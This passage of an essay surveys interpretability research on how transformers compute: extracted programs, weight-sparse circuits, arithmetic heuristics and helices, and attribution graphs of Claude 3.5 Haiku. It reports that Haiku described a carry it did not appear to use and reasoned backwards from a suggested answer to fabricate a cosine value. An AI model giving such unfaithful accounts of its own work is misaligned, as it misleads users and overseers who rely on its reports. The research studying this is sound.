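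They also trained ten models on each of the eight tasks, with different random seeds. On the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten models gave the same program. On the task of copying unique tokens, seven of the ten models generalised and seven yielded programs, three of them distinct. There were exceptions, including a task on which two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. Still, the results show that models can carry out the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The six models that used different heads for the name task may be another example.

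### Two heads for the name task

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a version of the name task that contains no English. Each prompt consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker that asks for the answer. With six names, there are 60 possible prompts. The models have no MLP layers and no layer normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

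A one-layer model with a single head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the model is always right. One head attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The other mainly raises the right name relative to the wrong one. In idealised form, the outputs add up to

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

Adhikari reports that this contrasting head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two does not repeat. This cannot be quite right, because in a one-layer model the score that the last position gives to an earlier token depends only on that token and its position. The balance of attention between the first two names is therefore the same whichever of them comes third. Adding the first two names and subtracting the third is a simpler rule that fits the evidence better. When Adhikari gave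 all the names the same embedding, the contrasting head did attend mostly to the third name's position.

On this reading, no part of the model detects a repeated name, whereas GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads that find the repeat and then suppress it. The three-step rule describes both models' answers equally well. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solves the task by passing information from one layer to the next. Even tiny models trained on the same 60 prompts can therefore use different methods.

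Adhikari suggests that broadly trained models may have more complicated circuits than a task requires because they must learn many tasks. That is plausible, but the tiny model also has a much easier problem than GPT-2 small does. Its names are always in the same places, and it is tested on the prompts it trained on. Subtracting whatever is in the third position would not work in English sentences, where the names can be almost anywhere.

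### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied models closer to ordinary language models. They trained transformers to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

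They then wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two next tokens and, for each task, pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do it. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

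One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as single neurons, and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. At each token, compute whether it is an opening quotation mark and, if so, which kind. The second value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one (two neurons in the first MLP layer).
2. From the end of the string, attend to the token marked as a quotation mark and copy its kind (one head in layer 10).
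3. Output a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

This accounts for every weight in the circuit. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit has almost 200,000 weights. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, so they also take part in other computations. Some of the nodes are harder to interpret on ordinary code than on the task.

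Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, uses the average as a measure of nesting depth, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. This method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than one open bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Few readable algorithms have predicted a type of mistake before anyone looked for it. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted would not have this weakness, because it compares the brackets with a start marker whose share shrinks at the same rate.

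Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

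A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the nonzero weights one at a time. A substantial fraction had a role that could be described individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### From small models to ordinary ones

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads found in real language models are some evidence for this. But they have not applied their method to a real language model. By their formula, the full program for GPT-2 small would have more than 10³² lines before pruning. Their method never writes out all of these lines, but it would still have to find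 the few that matter for a given task in a model that learned thousands of other things with the same weights.

Gao and colleagues are trying to explain dense models by training a sparse model alongside each one. Small translators, called bridges, convert activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They train the pair to give the dense model's usual output even when a run switches between them partway through. A circuit in the sparse model could then explain the dense model's behaviour. The results are preliminary, and researchers would still need to check that the dense model takes the same steps and does not merely arrive at the same activations.

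Dense models of similar ability, trained without sparsity, also failed to close long nested lists. They may average over the text in the same way, or they may fail for another reason. Finding out would require intervening on the depth signal inside a dense model.

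## Larger models: many partial rules at once

Nobody has extracted a complete program from an ordinary language model, but researchers have traced some of what these models compute. They often find several partial methods working at once, as in the mixture of rules for recalling who goes with what. Addition is a good test because the textbook algorithm, adding column by column and carrying, is so familiar. Language models seem to do something else, at least on short sums. One search found a carry variable in Llama that passed the search's test, although the model did not appear to use it.

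### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. It therefore receives "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and must produce 158 in a single step. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model turn them into an answer. Under mean ablation, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

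In each of those later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each neuron was for different pairs of numbers, and many showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number, or when the two numbers are equal.

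No single neuron picks out the answer, but their contributions add up. In this illustration, the first pattern is the real one just described, while the other two and all the amounts are invented:

| Candidate answer | "Between 150 and 180" | "Ends in 8" | "Between 140 and 160" | Total added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
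| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this use of many partial rules a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern.

They tested the account by removing neurons. When they set all the neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other prompts. Then, for each prompt, they removed the neurons whose patterns applied to it, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not apply. The labels therefore help predict which neurons a problem depends on.

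The heuristics are less useful for predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrongly answered prompts had more applicable neurons on average than correctly answered ones, contrary to their hypothesis that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the failures. Calculating that total requires running the model, so a list of heuristics alone would not be enough to predict which sums the model gets wrong.

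### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models and looked most closely at GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and got 80.5% of the sums right. They found that the model's representation of a number a is close to

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

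where C is a fitted matrix and each value of T adds its own cosine and sine. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they patched the fitted helix into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, it raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. They propose that GPT-J then adds by a method called the Clock algorithm:

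1. Represent a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Copy both to the last token (attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14).
3. Combine them into the helix for a + b (MLP layers 14 to 18).
4. Turn that helix into logits (MLP layers 19 to 27).

Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. The number 36 is six tenths of a turn around the circle of 10, and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of 100, the total is 95 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so they are easy to confuse. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, but 85 and 95 share a position there. Using both circles gives an accurate answer even if each is a little imprecise.

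The helix also helps to explain GPT-J's errors. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers ten away from the right answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common. Missed carries don't seem to cause the low answers, because the last digits added up to more than 10 no more often in these cases than in other errors. These patterns in the logits account for the size of the errors, but not for which sums the model gets wrong.

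The third step remains partly unexplained. The identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b) shows how a model could combine two helices, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in GPT-J.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts are largely compatible, because the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and it could get that information from the circle of 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the neurons kept about 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs.

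Researchers still disagree about how much of the computation the helix explains. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect. The evidence for a single orderly algorithm is therefore stronger for GPT-J than for the more accurate Llama.

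### The same sum in words

Models also have to add when a problem is written in words. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" with "two times one plus three" in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate the two forms. When they had to spell out the expression instead of calculating it, they used different circuits for the same input. Which circuit a model uses thus seems to depend more on the task than on the notation.

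Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found the same pattern among heuristic neurons in three Llama models, using problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. However, they copied activations from layers where the answer was already readable, so they may have just copied the answer. The failed run could have gone wrong much earlier, for example when the model parsed the word problem.

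### Carries in long sums

Some models write long answers one digit at a time, starting on the left. To write a digit, the model needs the carry from columns to the right that it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

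Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

In their model, Qwen's estimate equals Φ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The carry is wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. In 241 + 332 + 225, Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.98, so a small upward error would add a false carry. If σ were 0.1, this would happen about 42% of the time, but if Φ were 1.51, the chance of a wrong carry would be less than one in a million. Consistent with this model, Qwen's errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number and were rare in between.

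This is one of the few short accounts that indicate which inputs are likely to produce mistakes, and it needs only one adjustable number. The evidence that Qwen uses such a quantity is weaker, because it comes mostly from probes and maps of the activations. Wen and colleagues' result does not contradict the finding about GPT-J, which writes its two- and three-digit answers as single tokens.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that carries are difficult even for the strongest reasoning models. It questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful or only an incidental part of the computation. "Incidental" seems too strong for single-token sums, because removing the heuristic neurons destroys the model's accuracy, but the question is still open for long sums.

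### Attribution graphs

Many neurons in large models respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a computation neuron by neuron. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate a model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret because only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Replacing the MLP layers with this network gives a replacement model. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

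The replacement model is only an approximation. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values from that run.
2. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output, add the difference as an "error node".
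3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the routes from the prompt's words to the answer. The corrected model always gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, so this match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Researchers have to test the graph by changing features inside the original model.

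### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In another path, for the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Together the three paths give 95, and no step resembles carrying the one.

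The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold, a feature's input is the sum of a part from each number, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can in one step recognise all the pairs that add up to 5 and only those pairs, and the model has to detect particular pairs first.

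To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the activation of the "ends in 6" features. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

Haiku also uses the table entry outside arithmetic prompts. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, and Haiku correctly dates its volume 36 to 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when it does so. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the account developed on plain sums had predicted.

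Ameisen and colleagues found many features that match Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and they see the rough and exact paths as broadly consistent with the Clock. But some important features, such as those for numbers starting with a certain digit, do not fit a description in terms of circles.

### The model's own description

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it cannot completely rule out a carry, but the features it shows are enough to doubt Haiku's description.

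Even a calculation the model writes out before answering may not be how it reached the answer. In another test, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that someone had already got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to write 0.8 as the cosine. If so, suggesting a different answer should change the written calculation, and it did. When the problem required the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

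### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, such as "like". This suggests a short procedure:

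1. Identify the sound that the next line has to match.
2. Select candidate words with that sound that suit the poem.
3. Write a line that leads to one of them.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The interventions they tried at other positions in the line had no effect. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the relevant features.

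Haiku also uses several routes to one answer on other prompts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin, but it also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. A two-step algorithm correctly predicts this change but omits the direct route.

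A task about opposites comes closer to an algorithm with named variables. Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the researchers could change the operation, the word or the language separately. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages. But the researchers had to set those features to six times their normal strength, so this is weaker evidence than a swap that inserts an ordinary activation.

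### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

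The largest gap in the graphs is that they take the attention weights as given, so they do not explain why the model attends to one word and not another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. A graph of the name task would also leave most of the known mechanism unexplained, because most of it consists of heads that steer attention towards the right name.

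The replacement model may also make the computation look simpler than it is. Its features can write to many layers at once, so it tends to replace a long chain of steps with a short one. This could make a sequential procedure look like a set of parallel shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen each other over several layers, but the graph does not show this process. The evidence that models add numbers using heuristics does not depend on this method alone, since Nikankin and colleagues studied the models' own neurons. The rhyme and Dallas cases lack that independent support, although interventions in Haiku itself confirm their main steps.

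### Whether full reverse-engineering is a sensible aim

Lindsey and colleagues aimed to reverse-engineer language models, and their most consistent finding was how complicated the mechanisms are, even for simple prompts. They write that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe these mechanisms faithfully. This supports Buck Shlegeris's doubts about explaining models larger than toy models.

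Better tools may reveal more order. Nikankin and colleagues described an unordered bag of heuristics, and Ameisen and colleagues then showed how similar heuristics feed into one another. Ameisen and colleagues expect further progress from features that cover attention and from features at several levels of detail. But addition is unusually easy to study, because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from examples of ordinary text, such as labelling the feature for the pair 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as the reasons a model refuses a request.

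On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because the mechanisms in both developed without anyone designing them. Biologists can explain and treat many diseases without a complete description of a cell, so a partial account of a language model may also be worth having. How complete it needs to be depends on its use. A partial graph was enough to show that Haiku had worked backwards from a suggested answer, but to show that a model has no hidden goals, researchers would need to be confident they had missed nothing important. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they found no problem in a model using their present methods, this would be only very modest evidence that it is safe.
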